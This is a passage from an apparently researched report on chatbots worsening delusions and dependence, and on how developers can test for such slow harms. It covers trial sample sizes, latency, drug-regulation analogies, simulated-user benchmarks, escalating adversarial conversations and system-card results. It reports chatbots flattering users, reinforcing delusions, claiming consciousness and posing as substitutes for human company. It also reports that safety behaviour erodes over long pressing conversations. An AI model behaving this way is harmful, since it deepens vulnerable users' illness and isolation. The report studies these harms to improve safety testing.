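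Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI and 18% of those whose use was harmless. The 61% is imprecise because the group is so small, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 76%. It also doesn't show what proportion of first-episode patients chatbots harm, because calculating that would require the total number of first-episode patients at the hospital.

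People having a first psychotic episode may already have had another mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and was merely the subject of the delusion in six. They judged that it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

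The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712, or about one in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues describe this as the rate among people diagnosed with psychosis, but their denominator includes everyone who received mental health care, so the rate among people with psychosis must be higher. The count also depends on doctors asking about chatbots and recording the answer, so it is a poor guide to the risk for chatbot users in general.

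A Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, found 38 psychiatric patients whose mental health may have suffered from using chatbots. They were about 0.07% of the 53,974 patients whom the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services saw between September 2022 and June 2025. Delusions were the most common problem but affected only 11 of the 38, or 0.02% of all patients. The others had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The researchers searched clinical notes only for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and their misspellings, so they would have missed a note that named only another product. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or a kind of talk therapy.

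Aarhus University's *New research* reports that records of potentially harmful use became more common over time. But chatbots were spreading rapidly over the same period and doctors were hearing more about chatbots, so the increase does not show that they became more dangerous.

### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still doubt that chatbots make anyone ill. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so some will develop psychosis by coincidence. The public hears about the most dramatic cases, often more than once. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that 71 news articles covered 36 separate cases. The illness may also cause the heavy use, because people in early mania sleep less and talk more.

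People have long incorporated new technology into their delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis.

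The comparison with radio is weaker than it looks because a chatbot, unlike a radio, replies to the user's own belief at any hour and can add details that the user had not thought of. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project, 102 of which described delusions. The most common theme, present in 47 of them, was that the AI was conscious. In Moore's logs, chatbots often claim to be conscious, so they may well have supplied part of the delusion. This doesn't prove that chatbots made anyone more ill, since a person without one might have had an equally severe delusion about something else.

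Even if early illness leads to heavy use, the chatbot can still do harm. Someone in the first days of mania may tell a chatbot about a plan to save Europe, and praise from the chatbot could worsen the episode enough to put them in hospital. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot played this worsening role in most of their cases. They relied on clinical notes, though, and a better reply might not have helped these patients, since Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

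A rise in cases after a change of model would be harder to dismiss as coincidence. In the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4o's sycophancy and gave ChatGPT memory across chats, but they accept that growing use could also explain the pattern. The survey opened in August 2025, and people were perhaps most likely to report recent harm.

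Chatbots have probably worsened some people's delusions. The evidence that they cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker and comes mainly from a few individual cases. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Moore says that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals, and the logs don't justify a stronger claim. UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

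### Time to onset

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Østergaard and others, describes a minority of users who drift into delusions over days or weeks. The time varies more widely in individual reports, which also measure it from different starting points. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, gives a range for the 36 cases in the press.

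| Source | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| López González, on the woman at UCSF | Heavy use and lost sleep before the delusion | Several days |
| Munkholm and Østergaard | Intense use over which severe mania developed | Eight weeks |
| Aquilina | Oldest message in the log to the emergency visit | Three months |
| *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* | Exposure before harm in 36 press cases | From under 48 hours to weeks or months |
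| Morrin and colleagues | Length of chatbot use | Median of 12 months |

The 12-month figure is the easiest to misuse. Only 64 of the 185 reports gave a length of use, and the figure measures how long people had used the chatbot, not how long their delusions took to develop. Someone might use ChatGPT for spreadsheets for most of a year, then become delusional within two weeks of asking it about the nature of the universe. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the risk may emerge over sustained use, but their figure would be the same if it emerged quickly near the end of that use.

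The other intervals have errors in both directions. An emergency visit may come weeks after the first delusion, which makes the latency look too long. But researchers can only count people who have already become ill, and widespread heavy use of chatbots is recent, so the slowest cases may not have appeared yet, which would make the typical latency look too short.

Researchers could get a better estimate from chat logs by counting both the days and the messages between the start of heavy use and the first time a user states the delusion as fact. Moore's participants and their chatbots exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages per person, in some cases within months, while a light user might take years to reach that number. If onset depends on the number of messages, observing very heavy users for a few weeks could show what would happen to lighter users much later. If it depends on lost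 sleep and growing isolation, which take time to build up, more messages per day would shorten the wait less.

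## Calculating how many users to watch, and for how long

How many users a study of slow harms needs to watch, and for how many weeks, depends mainly on how common the harm is, how soon it appears and how often it happens to people who don't use the product. Nobody knows these figures well for chatbots, so the inputs below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### When no harm has appeared

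Suppose a developer follows 1,000 users for three months and none of them develops a delusion. The risk could still be 1 in 1,000, because at that rate more than a third of samples that size would contain no cases. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk. If none of n users comes to harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk is no more than about 3/n, which for 1,000 users is 3 in 1,000.

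Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains where the 3 comes from. If each user runs a risk p, the chance that one user escapes harm is 1 − p. The chance that all n users escape is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that one user's outcome doesn't affect another's. The highest risk that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

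(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small risks the solution is close to p = 3/n. Even with 20 people, the rule gives 15% when the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch was writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no serious complications. In the published series Eypasch examined, no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. By the rule of three, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the most informative series and 12 in 100 in the least informative.

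A developer can also use the rule to plan a study. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, it must follow about 30,000 users, all for longer than the harm takes to appear. It must also notice every case. If its monitoring catches only half, it needs about 60,000 users.

The upper limit is 3/n only when there are no cases. It rises to about 4.7/n after one case and about 6.3/n after two. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule is then no longer simple and is difficult to use for comparing options. This is a serious limitation for chatbots because people also become lonely or psychotic without them, so the developer needs a comparison group.

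### Comparing two groups

A planner first chooses a significance level and a power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. A two-sided test can detect a benefit as well as a harm. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. At 80% power, a trial will miss one in five real harms of the size it was designed to find.

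For a harm that each person either has or doesn't have, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of people harmed in the comparison group, and p₂ is the share harmed in the other group. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 to 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The part in square brackets reflects how much the two shares vary by chance.

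Detecting a large difference takes few observations. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used this formula to plan a comparison of medicines from official and informal sellers. The researchers expected 12.3% of the official samples and 28.2% of the informal ones to fail quality tests, and needed only 97 samples per group.

The effects of chatbots are usually smaller. In the month-long trial of warm and cold models, Kirk and colleagues estimated a number needed to harm of 23, or about 4.3 more people per 100. If 21% of people show the dependency profile with a cold model and 25.3% with a warm one, the sum is:

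n = 7.85 × (0.166 + 0.189) / 0.043² ≈ 1,500 people per group

Kirk and colleagues had only about 800 people on each side of this comparison. At that size, a two-sided test has about 53% power, so a repeat of the study would miss a real effect this large almost half the time. They used a one-sided test, which raises the power to about 65% but can't detect a reduction in harm.

A developer can watch far fewer users if it tests the conditions in which it expects the most harm. Kirk and colleagues found a difference of about nine points when they combined a warm model with emotional topics. Detecting a rise from 18% to 27% would require only about 330 people per group.

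Rare harms take many more users to detect. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases in 10,000, a developer needs about 235,000 users per group, and would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Academic researchers could hardly recruit that many people, but the largest chatbot companies could include them in an A/B test.

Many of the trials of dependence and sycophancy compared average questionnaire scores. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for such comparisons that simplifies to about 15.7/d² people per group, where d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

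| Difference (d) | People per group | Comparison with earlier trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 98 | About the group size in the Canadian trial of texting, chatbots and journals |
| 0.20 | 390 | The drop in satisfaction with other people after three weeks of sycophantic advice |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | The fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | The smallest effect that the French trial expected to detect |

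Researchers can reduce these numbers by also asking the same questions before the trial starts. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required sample by about half.

### Why more users cannot replace time

All of these sums assume that researchers watch each person for long enough. If a harm has a latency of L weeks and then strikes at a steady, low rate, the number of cases to expect is:

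expected cases = n × h × (T − L)

Here n is the number of users, h is the risk per user per week once the latency L has passed, and T is the number of weeks of observation. If T is no greater than L, the expected number of cases is zero, however many users there are.

Suppose the latency is four weeks and the risk after that is 1 case per 100,000 user-weeks. A developer that watches a million users for two weeks collects two million user-weeks but should expect no cases. If it watches 50,000 users for twelve weeks, it collects only 600,000 user-weeks, but 400,000 of them fall after the latency, so it should expect four cases. It would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one.

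A planner who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case needs about three expected cases, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The next table shows how many users that takes with the same latency and risk.

| Weeks of observation | Users needed | Total user-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
| 5 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 6 | 150,000 | 900,000 |
| 8 | 75,000 | 600,000 |
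| 12 | 37,500 | 450,000 |
| 28 | 12,500 | 350,000 |

Once the latency has passed, watching more users can partly make up for watching them for fewer weeks, and vice versa. But a longer test is safer if the planner has guessed the latency wrong. If the latency is really six weeks, a five-week test of 300,000 users will find no cases, while a twelve-week test of 37,500 users should still find about two.

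The formula is too strict in assuming that everyone has the same latency. Published reports of delusions describe onsets ranging from under 48 hours to months. If a tenth of the risk had a latency of only one week, the two-week test of a million users should produce about one case. A very large short test can therefore catch the fastest cases. The developer would still not know how many slower cases to expect, and the people who become ill fastest may differ from the rest, for example because they were already unwell.

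User-weeks can also mislead when a developer compares groups watched for different lengths of time. Bender and Beckmann (2019), in *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, describe a trial of a prostate cancer drug in which 20% of treated patients and 7.9% of untreated patients had hot flashes. But the typical treated patient was observed for 17.1 months and the typical untreated patient for 5.4, so the treated patients had more time to report a hot flash. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the number of events by the total time observed. That works if the risk is constant, but the risk of a harm with a latency rises over time.

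For example, suppose two groups use the same chatbot with the four-week latency. A group of 50,000 people followed for twelve weeks should have four cases, and a group of 100,000 followed for six weeks should have two. Both groups contribute 600,000 user-weeks, so the chatbot looks twice as dangerous in the first group. A developer could easily make this mistake by comparing long-standing users of an old model with recent users of a new one. In simulations, Bender and Beckmann found that rates per unit of time were an adequate substitute for survival methods if both groups had equal follow-up and no more than 25% of the comparison group had the event. They advise against using such rates when the comparison group's average follow-up is less than half the other group's. It is better to compare users at the same week of use.

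### Effects that grow gradually

Some harms start small on the first day and grow, so they have no latency in this strict sense. For these harms, a larger sample can make up for a shorter test. If the difference between two groups grows in proportion to time, a test one third as long has to detect a difference one third as large. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the shorter test needs nine times as many users.

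If the difference between groups grows steadily to 0.20 standard deviations after three weeks, a three-week test needs about 390 people per group. After one week the difference is only 0.067, so a one-week test needs about 3,500 per group. Testing that many people is expensive for a university but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The one-week test uses three times as many user-weeks but finishes two weeks sooner.

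The factor of nine holds only for effects that grow steadily from zero. With sycophantic advice, most of the shift in whom people wanted to consult emerged early, so a one-week test would need about as many people as a three-week test. Kirk and colleagues measured several differences early and late in their four-week trial, so their results can be used to check the rule. If each difference had grown steadily from zero, a one-week test would have needed 16 times as many people as a four-week test. The last column assumes that individual scores were equally spread out at both times.

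| Difference between groups, on a 100-point scale | Early | Late | People needed early, relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts, emotional against political topics | 4.15 (week 1) | 9.26 (week 4) | 5 times as many |
| Reliance, emotional against political topics | 7.21 (week 1) | 10.06 (week 4) | Twice as many |
| How engaging the model was, warm against cold | 11 (session 1) | 4 (session 20) | About one seventh |

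Much of each growing difference had already appeared by the end of the first week, so neither came close to the factor of 16. The engagement gap shrank, so the early test needs fewer people than a later one.

A large test in the first week also can't show whether a difference of 0.067 will triple by the third week, level off or vanish. A bigger sample only makes the estimate of the first-week difference more precise. To find out how the difference changes, a developer has to keep at least some users in their groups for the full three weeks.

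### Errors that larger samples do not fix

Some participants always leave a trial early. The usual way to allow for this, described by Hickey and colleagues, is to divide the required number of participants by the share expected to stay. A trial that needs 1,500 people per group and expects to lose 20% should recruit 1,875 per group. This only works if people leave for reasons unrelated to the outcome, but people who have been harmed may be the most likely to leave.

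In the earlier example, 25.3% of the 1,500 people with a warm model, or about 380, show the dependency profile. If a fifth of them stop answering and everyone else stays, the researchers lose only 5% of the group, which most would consider excellent retention. But the share with the profile among those who remain falls to 21.3%, almost the same as the 21% in the cold group, so nearly all of the harm disappears from the results. If a fifth of the affected people in the cold group also left, most of the difference would remain, because the two errors would largely cancel out.

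Dropout can also exaggerate dependence. If people who dislike a model leave and people who rely on it stay, average attachment among the remaining users will rise even if nobody has changed. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in dropout between their groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. It is better to keep surveying participants after they stop using the chatbot. Slides on drug trials from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, include follow-up after people stop treatment as part of a trial's design.

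The most susceptible users may come to harm early, which makes a product seem safer over time. Imagine 10,000 new users, of whom 100 are susceptible and run a 20% risk each week, while the rest run no risk. The first week should bring 20 cases, the second 16 and the ninth about three. Cases decline because fewer susceptible users remain unharmed, but each of those still runs the same 20% risk. The decline could therefore be mistaken for users adapting to the chatbot. For the same reason, a developer that tests a new model only on long-standing customers may underestimate its effect on new ones.

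A serious effect on heavy users can be hard to detect in an average across all users. Suppose a chatbot makes the heaviest 5% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is then 0.025 standard deviations, and a trial that sampled from all users would need about 25,000 people per group to detect it, compared with about 63 per group for a trial of heavy users alone.

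The developer must identify the heavy users before assigning them to a version, or it will undo the random assignment. But selecting people by their past use leaves out anyone who becomes a heavy user because of the new model.

Researchers who measure many outcomes are likely to find some differences by chance. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, a trial that tests each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each outcome at 0.25%. In the dependency example, this raises the required sample from about 1,500 to about 2,900 per group. Kirk and colleagues used a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of significant results that are false.

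Correcting for multiple outcomes in a safety test means using a stricter threshold for each one, which makes a real harm easier to miss if the sample stays the same. A developer could therefore make a product look safer just by adding irrelevant outcomes to the list. Developers would do better to name two or three main harms in advance and plan the sample size around them.

According to the FDA slides, drug trials usually have enough patients to test the main benefits but not the risks, and analysis of risks of particular concern typically focuses on estimating the risk and its uncertainty rather than on statistical significance. The same approach would make reassuring results about chatbots less misleading. If 21% of people in each of two groups of 1,500 show the dependency profile, the observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about three percentage points lower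 to three points higher, so the trial can't rule out 29 extra cases per 1,000 users.

### The numbers that drug regulators use

Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Their main standard is ICH E1, an international guideline for drugs that people take for more than six months to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out three levels of testing before approval.

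| Patients | Length of treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short | Describe the common short-term harms |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | See whether common harms increase or decrease, and find delayed harms that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients |
| 100 | 12 months | Look for serious harms that appear or worsen after six months |

The guideline is based on experience that most side effects first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months, so six months should be enough to show how they change over time. The group sizes fit the stated aim fairly well. If a harm affects 0.5% of patients within six months, a group of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one case, and a group of 600 has a 95% chance.

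The 100 patients are followed for a year to detect harms that take longer to appear. The guideline says that if none of them has a serious side effect, there is reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. This is the rule of three with n = 100. The guideline also says that the number is largely a judgement based on the chance of detection and on what is practical, and that trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

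*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) says that the guideline gives no rationale for its thresholds. That criticism is too harsh, given the 3% calculation. The paper's argument that the samples are too small to detect long-term events is stronger, and it calls for the guideline to be updated. EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists the guideline as the current version.

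Companies don't always show that they have met the standard. Bouwman and colleagues examined 154 drugs for long-term use that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023, leaving out drugs for rare diseases. Only 54% clearly met the six-month recommendation, and 73% clearly met the twelve-month one. But many of the others had incomplete public records. At six months, 57 drugs had no usable figure, and only 14 definitely had fewer than 300 patients.

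Under the guideline's exceptions, a company needs more patients or longer trials if there is reason to expect harms that develop late or grow over time, for instance because a related drug has caused them. Chatbots would arguably qualify, since earlier models have been linked to delusions and dependence. A company may also need a larger trial if the benefit is small, or if the drug could add to an illness that is already common, much as a chatbot could add to loneliness, which is also common.

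FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) says the 1,500 should include only people who took repeated doses, because many serious harms, such as liver damage, don't appear after a single dose. A chatbot developer could likewise leave out people who opened the product only once. In a trial with a million accounts, only a small fraction may still be using the chatbot in week four.

The randomised chatbot trials have had enough people to meet ICH E1 but have been too short. Kirk and colleagues recruited more than the 1,500 people that the guideline expects, but followed them for only four weeks. Meeting the guideline's numbers would still not be enough to detect the rarest harms. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users would probably not appear among 1,500 people, yet it would affect 50,000 people in a product with 500 million users. With that many users, even the 3% limit from the one-year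 group would allow for up to 15 million people being harmed.

Bouwman and colleagues describe a drug that was tested on a respectable number of patients but for too short a time. Picato, a gel for the skin condition actinic keratosis, won EU approval in 2012 after tests on 1,165 patients, none of whom had used it for more than three days. It was later associated with a higher rate of skin cancer and left the market in 2020. Bouwman and colleagues blame the short exposure, but cancer can appear long after treatment ends, so the trials probably needed longer follow-up more than longer use. Chatbot researchers could make the same mistake by sending their last questionnaire on the day participants lose access.

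## What can be tested before launch

Few developers wait months before a launch, so they look for slow harms with quicker tests. Some of these tests can stand in for weeks of use when a harm depends mainly on what the model writes, as sycophancy does, but none can for some harms that depend on what happens to the user afterwards. The argument against review before launch wrongly assumes that no quick test can stand in for weeks of use for any slow harm.

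### Simulated users

To simulate a vulnerable user, a tester gives a second model a description of a person, such as a man who has barely slept and believes he has found a hidden message in the prime numbers. The second model writes his opening message, reads the tested model's reply and answers in character. Each message responds to the last, so the conversation can go wrong in ways that a fixed list of questions would miss. A third model, or a person, then scores the tested model's replies.

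Sam Paech built Spiral-Bench, an early test of this kind that focuses on delusions. An open model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracies and AI consciousness. GPT-5 scores every reply on nine behaviours, including pushing back, suggesting outside help and reinforcing a delusion. In the first results, from summer 2025, GPT-5 scored about 87 for safety and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

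GPT-5 was grading its own replies, so its grades may be biased. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 14 of the same opening prompts and had research assistants grade the replies. Their main results were the same whether people or GPT-5 did the grading, though the human graders agreed with each other only moderately (correlation of 0.41).

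Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on ChatGPT's website and through the API, the programmers' interface that most automated tests use. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as on the website and suggested outside help one fortieth as often. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. Outsiders who test only through the API may therefore misjudge the product that people use. A developer can avoid this mistake by testing its own product.

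Models with similar average scores can also differ in when they behave well. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on.

Twenty turns is short compared with conversations in real cases. Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested longer conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing, and a classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

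In every case, between two thirds and three quarters of the fall had happened by the sixth reply, so a tester could find most of this deterioration in minutes. But someone who keeps demanding weapons information has little in common with someone who is lonely, so the result is weak evidence about dependence or delusions.

All these tests produce real evidence about the chatbot's replies, but any change in the user is made up. The clearest example is *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, with a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Delusional spirals became more common as sycophancy increased. If the equations describe a rational person correctly, even that person could spiral this way, but the experiment cannot show whether the equations are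 correct.

To make its simulated users more realistic, *AI Psychosis* (2026) modelled them on real people's Reddit posts. It used the posts because it had no records of the same people talking to chatbots. Without those records, it also could not check whether the simulated users changed as the real people would have.

Simulated users may also be too easy to deal with. According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), they disclose more than real users, are more easily satisfied and give more positive feedback, so tests may make the chatbot look better than it is. *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental-health test, reports that its early simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. They were later told to leave once they expected nothing more of value. This probably makes the average simulated user more realistic, but it may exclude the users most at risk, who keep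 talking late into the night.

Results can also depend on the simulated user. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with the personas in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025). In *FIGS* (2026), sycophancy rates barely changed when different models played the user, but failures on its other measure rose steeply when a stronger model did. A developer would be wise to try several personas and several user-playing models before trusting a good score.

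A simulated user has no life outside the conversation. It may well write "I've stopped seeing my friends" in its third simulated week, but only because that is a plausible thing to write. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and reaching hospital, all while chatting without a break, and ChatGPT responded positively. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become less realistic over long periods and cannot reveal new risks that are missing from the simulator's training data.

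### Real conversations continued by a new model

Testers can take a conversation that someone had with an older model and have the new model continue it, so that they don't have to make up the user's side. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, and *DelusionEval* did it with the chat histories of people whose delusions had been reinforced by chatbots.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to companionship and emotional conversations in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). They searched 3.2 million messages sent to ChatGPT for ones likely to provoke flattery, claims of human feelings or offers to replace human company. The resulting test, released in May 2026, has 969 opening messages, 322 real and 647 rewritten versions. A judge model checks whether each reply breaks rules drawn up with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety specialists.

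Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Huang and colleagues chose messages that older models had handled badly, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Across all 26 models, the most common failures included letting users treat the chatbot as a real person and presenting it as a substitute for human relationships.

Huang and colleagues also tested models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one was not. Most models kept roughly the same rank, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to eleventh and Opus 4.6 from sixth to fourteenth, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more in later turns. A developer that scored only first replies would have missed these drops.

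Five turns is still very short, but a deeper limitation is that the user's later messages are replies to the old model. Suppose the old model called someone's theory a breakthrough and the person wrote back in excitement. If the new model would have pointed out an error at the start, the test can't show whether the person would have accepted the correction, argued or closed the app. It therefore shows how the new model handles a situation it might never have created, and misses any that only the new model would create.

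Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a test called prefilling, in which a new model continues real conversations that users had shared as feedback, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This makes it harder for the model to change course. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of such conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental-health struggles, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

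The two methods gave very different impressions of sycophancy, and a developer that ran only the simulations would have thought the problem nearly solved. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5 and its sister models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. But when Opus 4.5 had to continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic did not limit this test to conversations in which the earlier replies were clearly wrong, so some may have needed no correction. It also attributes the low score partly to its decision to make Opus 4.5 push back less, after testers sometimes found the pushback excessive.

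### What recent system cards report

In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish results on several of these behaviours. Percentages in the table are the share of replies or conversations that the developer judged acceptable, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Model and date | Subject and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Updated GPT-5, October 2025 | Emotional reliance, difficult cases | 97.6%, up from 50.7% |
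| Updated GPT-5, October 2025 | Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, difficult cases | 92.6%, up from 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Suicide and self-harm, longer conversations | 86%; Opus 4.1 scored 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Sycophancy, continuing real conversations | Corrected course in 10% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance, simulated users | 96.3%; GPT-5.3 Instant scored 99.5% |
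| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Mental health, simulated users | 99.9%; GPT-5.3 Instant scored 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Self-harm, simulated users | 91.3%; GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Some results worse than for earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Emotional reliance in under-18s, difficult cases | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

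The large gains for GPT-5 are partly a product of how OpenAI built the test. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were handling badly. The old model was bound to score poorly on these, and a new model that made just as many mistakes, but on different cases, would have scored better. Human experts saw a smaller improvement. In difficult mental-health conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which is not the old model used in the test, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

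OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of unacceptable replies in its emotional-reliance test rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, a roughly sevenfold increase that was not statistically significant. A test that cannot distinguish an increase that large from chance is too small or too variable to be reassuring. OpenAI saw no increase in such replies in experiments with real users, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

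These checks sometimes change a product before launch. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by rewriting the instructions in its chat product. It reported that Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 handled user wellbeing about as well as earlier models. Such comparisons can catch a sudden deterioration, but they are little reassurance if the earlier models were already making people dependent over several months.

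The risks in test conversations are also becoming less obvious to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may intend self-harm or violence, so the model has to infer it from several messages. But every score in the table rates what a model wrote, so none shows whether a person slept less or became more attached to the model.

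### Early signals in real people

A short trial with real people can measure changes in the user directly. The earlier trials suggest several possible early signals, such as sadness when conversations end, a growing preference for confiding in AI, or a shift towards AI advice. Researchers have detected each of these within a week.

An early signal is useful before a launch only if models that increase it also cause more harm later. Finding that people who are sad to lose a chatbot in week one are lonelier six months later wouldn't show this, because lonely people may simply be more likely to miss it. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to different models, measuring the signal in the first week and following everyone for months.

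Suppose three models increase users' sadness at losing access by 2, 5 and 9 points, and increase loneliness six months later by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations. A developer could predict that a new model that increases sadness by 7 points would increase loneliness by about 0.06 standard deviations. If the 9-point model caused no extra loneliness, sadness at losing access would be a poor guide to a model's effect on loneliness, even if it accurately identified lonely individuals. Three models are far too few to establish such a pattern, and no randomised chatbot trial has run for six months.

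The little evidence that exists is discouraging. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness rose faster with warm models than with cold ones, but warmth made no measurable difference to psychosocial health. Either the faster rise in sadness is an early sign of harm that takes more than four weeks to appear, or it is a false alarm.

Anderson and colleagues propose judging models by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards personal goals. A developer could ask people a week after a conversation whether they followed the advice and were glad they did. Their answers would reflect the harm more closely than a thumbs-up does, and a week fits within many review periods. But someone who cut off a friend with a chatbot's help may feel no regret after a week, and Anderson and colleagues do not show that early regret predicts later outcomes.

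An early signal can also stop predicting later harm once developers train models to improve it. A chatbot trained to say goodbye cheerfully might leave people less sad at the end of each conversation but just as dependent on it. For now, early signals are better grounds for running a longer trial than for skipping one.

### Evidence from an earlier model

By the time a developer finishes a new model, people may have used the previous one for months. If the developer followed those users properly, and the new model behaves in the same way, some of the evidence should carry over, which could save a great deal of time. GPT-4o's GG version was apparently ChatGPT's default for four months, which would have been ideal for gathering this evidence if OpenAI had measured how its users fared.

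Two models with similar overall scores may not be equivalent. Huang and colleagues found that Claude's overall rate of broken rules hardly changed between February and September 2026. Yet Opus 5.5 failed to make clear that it was an AI more often than Opus 4.7 did, by 16.3 percentage points. A user who comes to believe that someone is really there may be affected in ways the average score would hide.

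A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. In August 2025, the GPT-5 version that Kirgis and colleagues accessed through the API showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same name.

Some changes should rule out carrying evidence over unless a new trial supports it:

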